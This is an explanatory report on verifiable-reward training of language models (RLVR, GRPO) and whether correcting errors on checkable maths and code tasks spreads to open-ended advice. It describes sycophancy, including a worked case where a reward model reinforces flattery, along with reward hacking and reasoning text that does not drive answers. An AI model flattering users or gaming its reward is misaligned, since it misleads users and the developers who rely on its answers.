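# Training on checkable tasks and the uneven correction of AI errors

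## How verifiable-reward training works and which errors it reaches

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a task, a second program called a checker marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The checker can compare a final number with a known answer, run code against tests or, if it is a proof assistant, check a formal proof line by line. Developers have used RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, and models make far fewer errors in both than they did two years ago.

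Much of what people ask of models has no checker. If a model writes a formal proof with a gap, the proof assistant rejects it, the attempt earns no reward, and the next update makes that line of argument a little less likely. But if the same model tells a user that leaving a salaried job to open a restaurant is a brave and well-timed plan, although the savings the user has described would last only four months, no program rejects the advice. The user is probably pleased, and if the restaurant fails a year later, nobody reports the failure to the model's developer.

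Training on proofs acts directly on the first error, but its effect on the second, if any, is much less clear. In this report, a checked task is one whose answers a checker can mark automatically, and an open-ended task, such as giving advice or weighing an argument, is one with no automatic check. Correction means a lasting fall in the rate of an error, caused by training. Transfer means a change in behaviour, for better or worse, on tasks that the training did not include.

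### The stages of training

A model reaches RLVR only after a good deal of other training, and the earlier stages determine what RLVR has to work on.

In pre-training, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned much mathematics, programming and general knowledge, along with the mistakes in the text, but it continues passages and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Next, in preference training, people, or models standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and the model is trained towards the answers they prefer. One method uses a reward model, a separate model trained on such comparisons to score whole answers. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model directly from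 the compared pairs. Preference training can be used on open-ended tasks, since a person can prefer one piece of advice to another, but it rewards whichever answer the judge liked.

RLVR is newer than SFT and preference training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name and placed it last, after the other two, in a fully public recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. The recipe used about 940,000 prompts for SFT and about 350,000 preference pairs, but only about 30,000 prompts for RLVR. Half of the RLVR prompts came from two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), for which the checker extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one. The other half asked for text under a constraint that a small function could test, such as a fixed number of paragraphs.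 Such a function can count the paragraphs of an essay but cannot judge their quality.

### The objective and one worked update

Let $\pi_\theta$ stand for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $x$ for a task and $y$ for an answer that the model samples. RLVR looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

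The first term is the average mark. The function $v$ is the checker, which returns a fixed positive number for a correct answer (10 in Tülu 3, more often 1) and 0 for anything else. The second term is a penalty for how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Some developers leave the penalty out to let the model explore more. But as Lambert and colleagues lowered $\beta$ and the model moved further from its starting point, its average score across all their tests typically fell, even where its marks on the training problems held up.

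Preference training with a reward model has nearly the same objective. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Where and What to Reward?*, and the only change is that a learned score $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaces the checker's mark $v(x,y)$. The learned score can cover any request because it needs no reference answer, while the checker's mark requires a task that comes with an answer or a test.

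To maximise the objective, a training procedure has to turn marks into adjustments, and the most widely used one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Its originators introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The older procedure, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer ought to do, so that the update can depend on whether the answer beat the estimate. GRPO drops the second network. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. The number that results is the answer's advantage:

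$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the mark of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the marks of all $G$ answers in the group.

If a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, its marks are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong marks is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ with $k$ of $G$ answers correct, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8$, or 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers in proportion to 1.73 and lowers that of every token in the six wrong ones in proportion to 0.58. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. GRPO also clips the change to limit how far one batch of lucky or unlucky samples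 can move the model.

The same formula gives very different pushes for other results:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean mark | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
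| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | none |

In the top and bottom rows every mark equals the mean. There is nothing to compare, and the group teaches the model nothing about which answers to favour. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a neat general version of this. For right-or-wrong marks, the whole update from one question equals the standard deviation of the group's marks multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. An evenly split group pushes hardest and a unanimous group does not push at all. (The drift penalty, where a developer uses one, still acts on a unanimous group, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out. It pulls the model back towards the reference copy and has no bearing on right and wrong.)

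Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of eight is unanimous with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$. That is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time, about 66% for one it solves once in twenty attempts and about 92% for one it solves once in a hundred. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using a small Llama model's solve rates over 64 attempts at each problem. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Larger groups would reduce that share, but 11.2% of the problems would give no signal at any group size, because the model had solved them either always (7.2%) or never (4.0%). These figures come from one fixed model's solve rates, not a training run, and the share would shift as a model improved. Whatever the share, this kind of training strengthens answers that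 the model already produces some of the time. It cannot correct an error that appears in every sample until something else, such as an easier related problem or a worked example, leads to a first success.

The checker usually sees only the final answer, and GRPO spreads the resulting advantage evenly over all the tokens that led to it. If a correct answer contains a false step, that step is reinforced along with the rest, and training discourages such steps only on average, over many problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of reward design, attributes the difficulty of assigning credit to this sparse reward, a single number at the end of a long chain of reasoning. GRPO also gives a correct answer a larger advantage the rarer it is within its group, as the table's second row shows. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026)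 points out that the rare success may be a guess, in which case GRPO gives its largest individual weight to an answer that sound reasoning did not produce.

### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

None of the techniques was new in 2024. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods that trained models on their own successful reasoning, and they credit previous work with using answer-matching to improve performance in mathematics alone. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with scores from a trained reward model rather than a checker. In November 2024, Tülu 3 added the name RLVR and showed that checked rewards could be part of a general recipe for training an assistant, covering instruction-following as well as mathematics.

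The method became famous two months later, when DeepSeek released the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature that September, gives a fuller account and describes two models. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team trained a large base model with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems, without any SFT. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed tags. The team sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers in total.

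On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of this training to 77.9% at the end. The answers also grew longer. The model increasingly checked and reconsidered its own steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so. These habits may carry over to tasks outside mathematics.

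R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and Guo and colleagues describe its performance in writing and open-domain question answering as limited. They built the second model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating methods: a small SFT stage on readable examples, RLVR on reasoning problems, a larger SFT stage that included writing and other general material, and a final round of reinforcement learning that combined checked rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They avoided learned reward models for the reasoning problems because, in their experience, models find ways to exploit them during large-scale training. Even for general requests, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing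 what the task was meant to require.

The team tested the model after each stage, so their results give a rough first picture of which skills checked rewards affect. The RLVR stage on reasoning problems raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0% and the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, from 57.5% to 63.5%. On two tests of how well a judge likes a model's replies to general requests, the same stage produced a modest gain (AlpacaEval 2.0, from 50.1% to 55.8%) and a modest loss (Arena-Hard, from 77.0% to 73.2%). The large gains on both tests came in the final round, which used preference rewards. These results cover only one model family, and a judge's preference is only a loose measure of good advice.

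### How far errors have fallen, and what shares the credit

Models have improved quickly since then. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the institute Epoch AI assembled to be hard for AI to solve. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43 in September 2026. The two figures are for different versions of the test, so they are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is large under any plausible adjustment.

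In a small experiment by Yin and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came from better reasoning rather than from learning to put the answer where the checker looks for it. They trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 competition problems with a rule-based checker, then sorted its errors on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of answers, which accounts for 7.0 points of the 8.2-point rise. Formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, which accounts for the other 1.2 points.

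It is harder to say how much of the wider fall RLVR caused, because scale, tools and other kinds of training changed over the same period. The contributions are easiest to separate in open projects that publish scores for every training stage. For the smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.2% after SFT to 84.3% after preference training and 87.6% after RLVR. Preference training added more than twice as much as RLVR, even though the test consists entirely of checkable sums. But for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, preference training lowered accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%.

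The Tülu figures also suggest how much scale matters. Before any RLVR, the largest model scored 94.2% on GSM8K, well above the smallest model's score after RLVR. The content of pre-training matters too. *DeepSeekMath* reports that further pre-training a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text raised its GSM8K score from 2.9% to 20.5% without reinforcement learning. In the same set of experiments, a version pre-trained on code solved 3.6% of MATH problems unaided and 10.0% when it could write and run Python. Using more computation to answer each question also helps. When Guo's team had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem many times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7% without further training.

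Yin and colleagues challenge the checker's importance more directly. They trained the same base model on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model that never saw a reference answer, and it reached 79.2% on MATH500, within a point of the model trained on mathematics with a checker. They suggest that a strong reward model may encode something about correctness. The model trained with a checker still did better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% on recent AIME papers. The runs also took only a few hours on a single machine, so they can't show what happens over millions of marked attempts, when a learned reward has far more time to go wrong. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that every gain in mathematics comes from the checker.

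### Why some tasks have no checker

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that RLVR has centred on mathematics and coding because a program can verify answers there deterministically, for instance against a known solution. Other tasks are unsuited to this kind of checking for at least four different reasons, which call for different remedies.

In some tasks, experts agree about what is right but no program can grade the answer. Ten historians may well agree on whether a summary of a treaty omits the clause that mattered most, but no answer-matcher or unit test will find the omission. Similarly, a program generally can't check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose until somebody translates it into the language of a proof assistant. The obstacle is technical, and more of these tasks become checkable as people build new checkers. But a new checker may measure only part of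 the skill, as the functions that count paragraphs do.

For some other questions, the outcome would show whether an answer was right, but it comes too late to use in training. Someone could in principle record whether a career change worked out, but the result takes years, depends partly on luck, and doesn't show how the alternative would have gone. Reinforcement learning needs millions of scores, promptly. Even much shorter delays cause problems. Guo and colleagues explain that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and that R1 improved little there as a result. Because software comes with tests, faster evaluation could ease that problem, but there is no comparable way to speed up the outcome of a career change.

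A third obstacle is that good answers can differ in many ways. A lesson plan can be accurate but dull, lively but too long, or well paced but wrong for the age group. A teacher could judge each quality separately, and some developers have judge models (language models that grade answers) score a list of written criteria. But training needs one number for each answer, so somebody has to decide how much liveliness makes up for how much inaccuracy, and training will lead the model to produce answers that fall short on whatever the chosen weights undervalue. Guo and colleagues concede that dependable rewards are hard to construct for some tasks, and they give writing as an example.

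People also disagree on some questions because their values differ. Two careful advisers with the same facts may disagree about whether a family should move a frail parent into a care home against her wishes, because one puts safety first and the other independence. More expertise would not resolve their disagreement, and neither would a better automatic checker, because the checker needs an answer key and whoever wrote the key would be taking a side.

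A real request often combines several of these obstacles with parts that a program could check. The user who wants to open a restaurant is asking about an outcome years away and about how much security is worth giving up for a different sort of life. But a program could use simple division to check whether the savings last four months.

### Errors of ability and errors of disposition

A model that can pass a mathematics olympiad can do that division. If it praises the plan without mentioning the result, the cause is not an inability to do the arithmetic. Errors of ability occur when a model cannot find the better answer, and errors of disposition occur when it can find the better answer but does not give it. The standard example of a disposition error is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Sycophancy is also a bias because,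 unlike a random slip, it leans the same way across many cases.

Changing how a request is framed can often show whether an error comes from a lack of ability or from disposition. The user might present the restaurant plan as a stranger's and ask for its weakest point. If the model now names the four months of savings, it had the ability, and something about the original request kept it from giving that answer. If it still misses the problem under every framing, even with ample room to reason, it more likely lacks the ability to find it. Some cases fall in between, such as a model that would find the flaw if it reasoned for longer but seldom does so unprompted. Flattery is not the only error of disposition. Pan and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that models frequently fail to act on correct knowledge that they demonstrably hold.

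On a checked task, it hardly matters whether the model could not do better or merely did not. A wrong answer loses the reward either way, and as long as some samples are correct, GRPO makes correct answers more common. Suppose instead that the model answers the open-ended restaurant question eight times, with two answers candid about the savings and six flattering. The better answers make up the same proportion of the samples as in the worked example, and the update could favour them in the same way, but without marks there is no update. If the marks come from a reward model that has learned people's preference for encouragement, the flattering answers might score 1 and the candid ones 0. (Actual reward models give graded scores, but the direction would be the same.) The formula then assigns +0.58 to each flattering answer and −1.73 to each candid one, so the same procedure that corrects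 errors in algebra would reinforce the flattery.

Better reasoning could help a model notice a risk it used to miss, which would reduce errors of ability even on tasks that no checker covers. It would not obviously help a model that already notices the risk, because that model needs to change how it tends to respond to what it notices. Whether training on mathematics and code changes such tendencies is a separate empirical question that cannot be answered from a mathematics score.

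There are four main views of what happens to errors on tasks that no program can grade. The first is that correction stays with the checked tasks, because rewards shape only the behaviour that earns them, and errors in advice and judgment remain roughly as they were. The second is that correction spreads, because a model that has learned to test its steps and abandon bad ones will also do so when it weighs an argument. The third, more pessimistic view is that the training adds new errors elsewhere, for instance by rewarding tricks that satisfy a faulty checker and then appear in other work. The fourth is that judge models and written criteria can grade the tasks that programs can't, and so extend correction to them. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone might think that skill in reasoning spreads from mathematics to advice but candour does not.

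## The case that correction stays local and the case that it spreads

People who think correction stays with the checked tasks can accept that models have also become better at other work, but they doubt that training on mathematics and code reliably causes the improvement. People who expect correction to spread think it does.

### Tasks that a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, presents the local view in *Verifiability* (2025) by comparing neural networks with earlier computers. He argues that in the 1980s the best guide to whether a computer would take over a job was whether somebody could write down its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. People who build neural networks instead set an objective and search for a network that meets it, so he thinks the best guide now is whether a program can verify the result.

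On this account, a model improves quickly at tasks it can practise. Such a task must be resettable, so that the model can start a fresh attempt; efficient, so that it can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can mark each one. Writing a formal proof meets all three requirements, while deciding whether to open a restaurant, which the user can do only once, meets none. For tasks of the second kind, Karpathy writes, improvement has to come from generalisation, which he treats as something to hope for, or from weaker means such as imitation.

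He uses the thesis to explain why the frontier of AI is "jagged", meaning that models outdo experts at some tasks but fail at others that look easier. The Indian Express gives an example. A few months after AI systems solved five of six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. This is only one trick question, and developers have since replaced the models, so the example illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure it.

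There is a similar gradient within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes its largest claims about software tasks that require few new ideas and whose results take little effort and few resources to verify. Even for these, it estimates that a model would be 90% reliable only on tasks that would take a person hours or days, not months.

Karpathy's thesis is about how fast skills improve. It does not imply that skills improve only if a program can check them, or that everything a program can measure is worth improving. His examples of verifiable quantities include the time people spend watching videos.

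Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, holds a milder version of the local view. In June 2026 he granted that some of the skill gained on checked tasks carries over to open-ended ones, but he expected skill on open-ended tasks to level off lower. On his view, both kinds of skill can rise together for some time before they separate, so only later results on open-ended tasks could refute it.

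In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord gave a reason to distrust some of the apparent gains. He expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a leading model, plus other mistakes that a non-specialist would miss. He thinks this is partly because models produce answers their users will find convincing, as the writer of a persuasive essay does. Models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, but he suspects that their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to falsify rather than more accurate. Ord is reporting impressions rather than error counts, but if he is right, a survey that asks people whether the answers seem good will overstate the improvement.

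### Habits that might serve any problem

Ord disputes *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI research that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published in early June 2026. Its co-author Jack Clark told Axios (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026) that the company's evidence pointed to faster progress in the coming years. The essay calls a stall in progress unlikely, arguing that every capability Anthropic can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

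The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own use of Claude for programming. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, those with no clear specification, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. With little guidance from the engineer, Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days a person would have needed.

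But a model debugging a crash can run the program and see whether it still crashes. The task is open-ended because nobody has specified the solution, yet running the program soon reveals a wrong one. There is no comparable check on bad advice about a restaurant. Another Claude model also decided which sessions counted as successes, so the figure depends on that model's standards. The result shows that skill extends well beyond exercises with an answer key, but not how far it extends to tasks where errors stay hidden.

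A second test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working on an open-ended problem, had sent the session off course. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the rise between models is more informative than either score. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

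The essay also concedes points that bring it closer to Ord's position. It reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, allows that the curve may yet flatten, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods can supply that judgment. It does not credit the gains to RLVR in particular. The essay and Ord agree that the curve has risen, and their remaining disagreement is about its future.

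The evidence so far is a trend, which does not explain why practice at proofs would improve advice. One explanation is that good reasoning consists partly of habits that apply across subjects. A proof fails if it assumes a condition the problem never stated, so training on proofs favours checking what is given. The restaurant plan also assumes, without stating it, that the business will cover its costs within four months. A model that tries another method when the first one fails might also suggest that the user start with a weekend stall and keep the job. And a model that rereads its algebra and finds a lost minus sign might also find that the figures in a plan it is praising do not add up.

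A network might learn these habits in a general form, because it uses one set of parameters for all its work and trains on checked problems in algebra, geometry, logic and code. A single habit of looking for errors helps with all of them, and learning a separate habit for each field would presumably take more examples.

Among studies of the training itself, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) best supports the view that correction spreads. Wen, Liu and colleagues point out that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. They argue that RLVR improves the reasoning even though it checks only the answer, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. In a training run they followed, sound reasoning became more common from the early stages, including on test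 questions the model had not seen, though those questions were still mathematical.

Other work suggests that the choice of training tasks matters a good deal. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) finds that RLVR sometimes rewards strategies general enough to help with unfamiliar kinds of task, and sometimes narrower ones. Switching to training problems with a one-to-one structure substantially improved transfer because it changed which strategies earned the reward. These problems were not harder across the board, and they resembled the test problems less. For *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a small model on puzzles and measured whether its answers depended on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning could support them. Training tended to improve both on tasks such as advanced geometry, but rewarding right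 answers guaranteed neither. A model can therefore learn to write "let me check that" even if the check has little influence on its conclusion.

### A calculation with shared parameters

A small calculation shows what the two views disagree about. Let $c(\theta)$ be the log-odds that a model with parameters $\theta$ succeeds at a checked task, and let $b(\theta)$ be the log-odds that it gives a biased answer to an open-ended one. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for an even chance, and adding 3 to it multiplies the odds by about 20. Training on the checked task moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises $c$ fastest, which is its gradient $\nabla c$. To a first approximation the two log-odds then change by

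$$\Delta c=\eta\,\|\nabla c\|^2,\qquad \Delta b=\eta\,\nabla c\cdot\nabla b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta b=\rho\,\Delta c\quad\text{with}\quad \rho=\frac{\nabla c\cdot\nabla b}{\|\nabla c\|^2}.$$

The overlap $\rho$ is how much the bias moves for each unit of movement on the checked task. It is zero if the two behaviours depend on the parameters in unrelated ways.

Suppose that training raises the checked log-odds by 3, enough to take a success rate from 18% to 82%, and that the model gave the biased answer with probability 0.30 beforehand. If the overlap stays the same throughout, the outcome is as follows:

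| Overlap | Log-odds of the biased answer before | Change | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| +0.2 | −0.85 | +0.6 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.2 | −0.85 | −0.6 | −1.45 | 0.19 |

The checked task improves by the same amount in every row, so a developer who watches only the mathematics score cannot tell the rows apart. The reward also does not favour the bottom row over the middle one, because $b$ does not appear in the objective. In these terms, the local view is that overlaps are close to zero for most open-ended errors, and the view that correction spreads is that they are mostly negative. The overlap might well differ between biases and between models. Even a small overlap can matter, since one of 0.05 would have the same effect as one of 0.2 if training moved the checked log-odds four times as far.

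Assuming a constant overlap is a fair approximation for RLVR, though it would be a poor one for some other kinds of training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several published models with straight-line approximations, which assume that the gradients don't change during training. The KL divergence between the real model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with SFT. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the team also computed the inner products of gradients for pairs of examples, the numerator of $\rho$, and found that reinforcement learning changed them only slightly. The same computation for a proof and a request for advice would estimate their overlap directly. The approximation became less accurate in longer training, so the table is a better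 guide to short runs than to long ones.

### Which biases cost reward

The reward does bear on a bias that shows up in the checked tasks themselves and affects the marks there. Wen and colleagues prove a theorem from which the exact condition follows. They consider attempts with sound reasoning and attempts without it, and show that GRPO gives the sound ones a positive advantage on average, provided that sound reasoning makes a right answer more likely. Their algebra works for any other trait of an answer. Let a share $q$ of the attempts have the trait, let $\alpha$ be the chance that an attempt with the trait is correct, and let $\beta$ be the chance for an attempt without it. In a large group, the average advantage of the attempts with the trait is

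$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks. The sign depends only on $\alpha-\beta$. If the trait makes correct answers less common, training discourages it. If the trait makes no difference, training applies no systematic pressure in either direction, and if it goes with correct answers, training reinforces it.

A related result describes where such training ends up. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove under idealised conditions that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards arrives at the always-correct model that is closest to the starting one. For a single problem, that means dropping the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their old proportions. The trait's final share is then its share among the answers that were already correct. With a trait that starts in 30% of attempts, the two results give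 these figures:

| Correct with the trait | Correct without it | Average advantage with the trait | Trait's share after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | −0.28 | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | +0.28 | 39% |

Even the harmful trait in the first row does not disappear, because some answers that have it are correct and still earn the reward. Real training covers many problems at once and might reduce the trait further, but the reward does nothing to reduce the trait in the second row.

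The training reliably removes a bias only if the bias lowers reward on the checked tasks. A bias that doesn't may still shrink because its overlap happens to be negative, but a developer has no grounds to count on this. Flattery, for example, doesn't lower reward on ordinary competition problems, because they involve nobody to flatter. If a developer added a user's confident but wrong guess to each problem, a model that went along with the guess would lose reward, and that kind of deference would begin to fall.

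Meeting the condition does not ensure that correction reaches the open-ended task. The model might learn to contradict users about integrals but keep agreeing with them about business plans, since it can easily tell the two kinds of request apart. Training can also strengthen or weaken a trait because the trait correlates with correctness. If confident wording tends to appear in correct solutions, training will reinforce the confidence along with whatever made the solutions correct, and the model may then sound equally confident when recommending restaurants.

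Those who think training builds general habits are right that it reinforces checking premises and noticing mistakes, since both help with proofs. But many faults in advice have no effect on a mathematics score, which supports the view that correction stays local.

### Whether training adds abilities or only favours some answers

Several groups have tried to determine how much RLVR changes a model. If it only brought out solutions the base model could already produce, the claim that it builds new habits of reasoning would look weaker.

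Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, opened the dispute using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves one problem on half its attempts and another on 2%, and that after training it solves the first on 95% and the second never. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 26% to 47.5%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model will solve only the first.

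Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when both had many. On Minerva, one of the mathematical tests, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The team concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning and that RLVR only made them more frequent. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concludes that the usual training recipe mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve and does not expand it.

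Wen and colleagues object that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. They counted an attempt as successful only if a judge model also found the reasoning correct, and by that measure a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Their objection is much stronger for mathematics, where an answer may be a small whole number, than for programming, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue's team had also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, at least one attempt was sound throughout. That sample is small, and the judge model in Wen's study could be wrong, so neither team has fully answered the other.

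More recent studies suggest that the totals hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the difficulty to problems on which every attempt fails, since they provide no training signal, and argues that a well-ordered curriculum can extend what a model can solve.

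Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of training depended on the difficulty of the problems. They trained a small model on the easy part of a collection of mathematics problems, on the hard part or on all of it. Given 128 attempts at each problem in an olympiad-level test, the base model solved 68.8% of the problems. Training on hard problems raised this to 69.9%, while training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4% and training on everything lowered it to 67.9%. With longer training on hard problems, the model solved steadily more of the problems that the base model could not, but it forgot how to solve easier ones. They think this explains the conflicting results, since forgetting does little harm in unfamiliar domains where the base model could solve few problems to begin with. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also attributes much of the disagreement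 to how well the base model already suits the task.

All of this concerns ability on checked tasks and bears only indirectly on advice. Even if RLVR only makes existing good answers more frequent, that could be enough to correct a good deal of advice. In the earlier example, two of the model's eight answers about the restaurant were candid, so it would need only a reward that favoured such answers, not a new ability.

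### How far the model moves

Measurements of how much training changes a model favour the local view more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. As the new skill improved, performance on the unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task best predicted how much performance fell. Reinforcement learning kept that divergence small because it trains a model on answers the model already tends to give.

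The team counts this stability as an advantage because they were studying how models forget. The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that training on mathematics will rid a model of its misconceptions, because it is what we would expect if the overlap were near zero. But the team compared the methods on a single combined measure of earlier skills, in which a fall on one test can cancel a rise on another. They also leave open whether the result holds for the largest models.

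Training also changes few of a model's individual word choices, but those few can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the next-token predictions of a 32-billion-parameter base model with those of two versions trained by RLVR. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The researchers then had the base model write answers, substituting the more conservatively trained version's choice wherever the two strongly disagreed. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to about 25%, which matched the trained version. Substituting the base model's choices into the trained version's answers removed the gain. At most of the points of disagreement, the trained version's first choice was already among the base model's top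 three.

A small average change can thus have large effects if it falls in the right places, and the changes were most concentrated near the beginning of an answer. The opening matters in advice too, since a reply that begins by calling the restaurant plan brave will probably continue differently from one that begins by asking about the savings. So RLVR could change a bias even though it leaves most of a model's predictions unchanged. These measurements came from answers to mathematics and science questions, and researchers would have to repeat them on requests for advice to learn whether the same pattern holds there.

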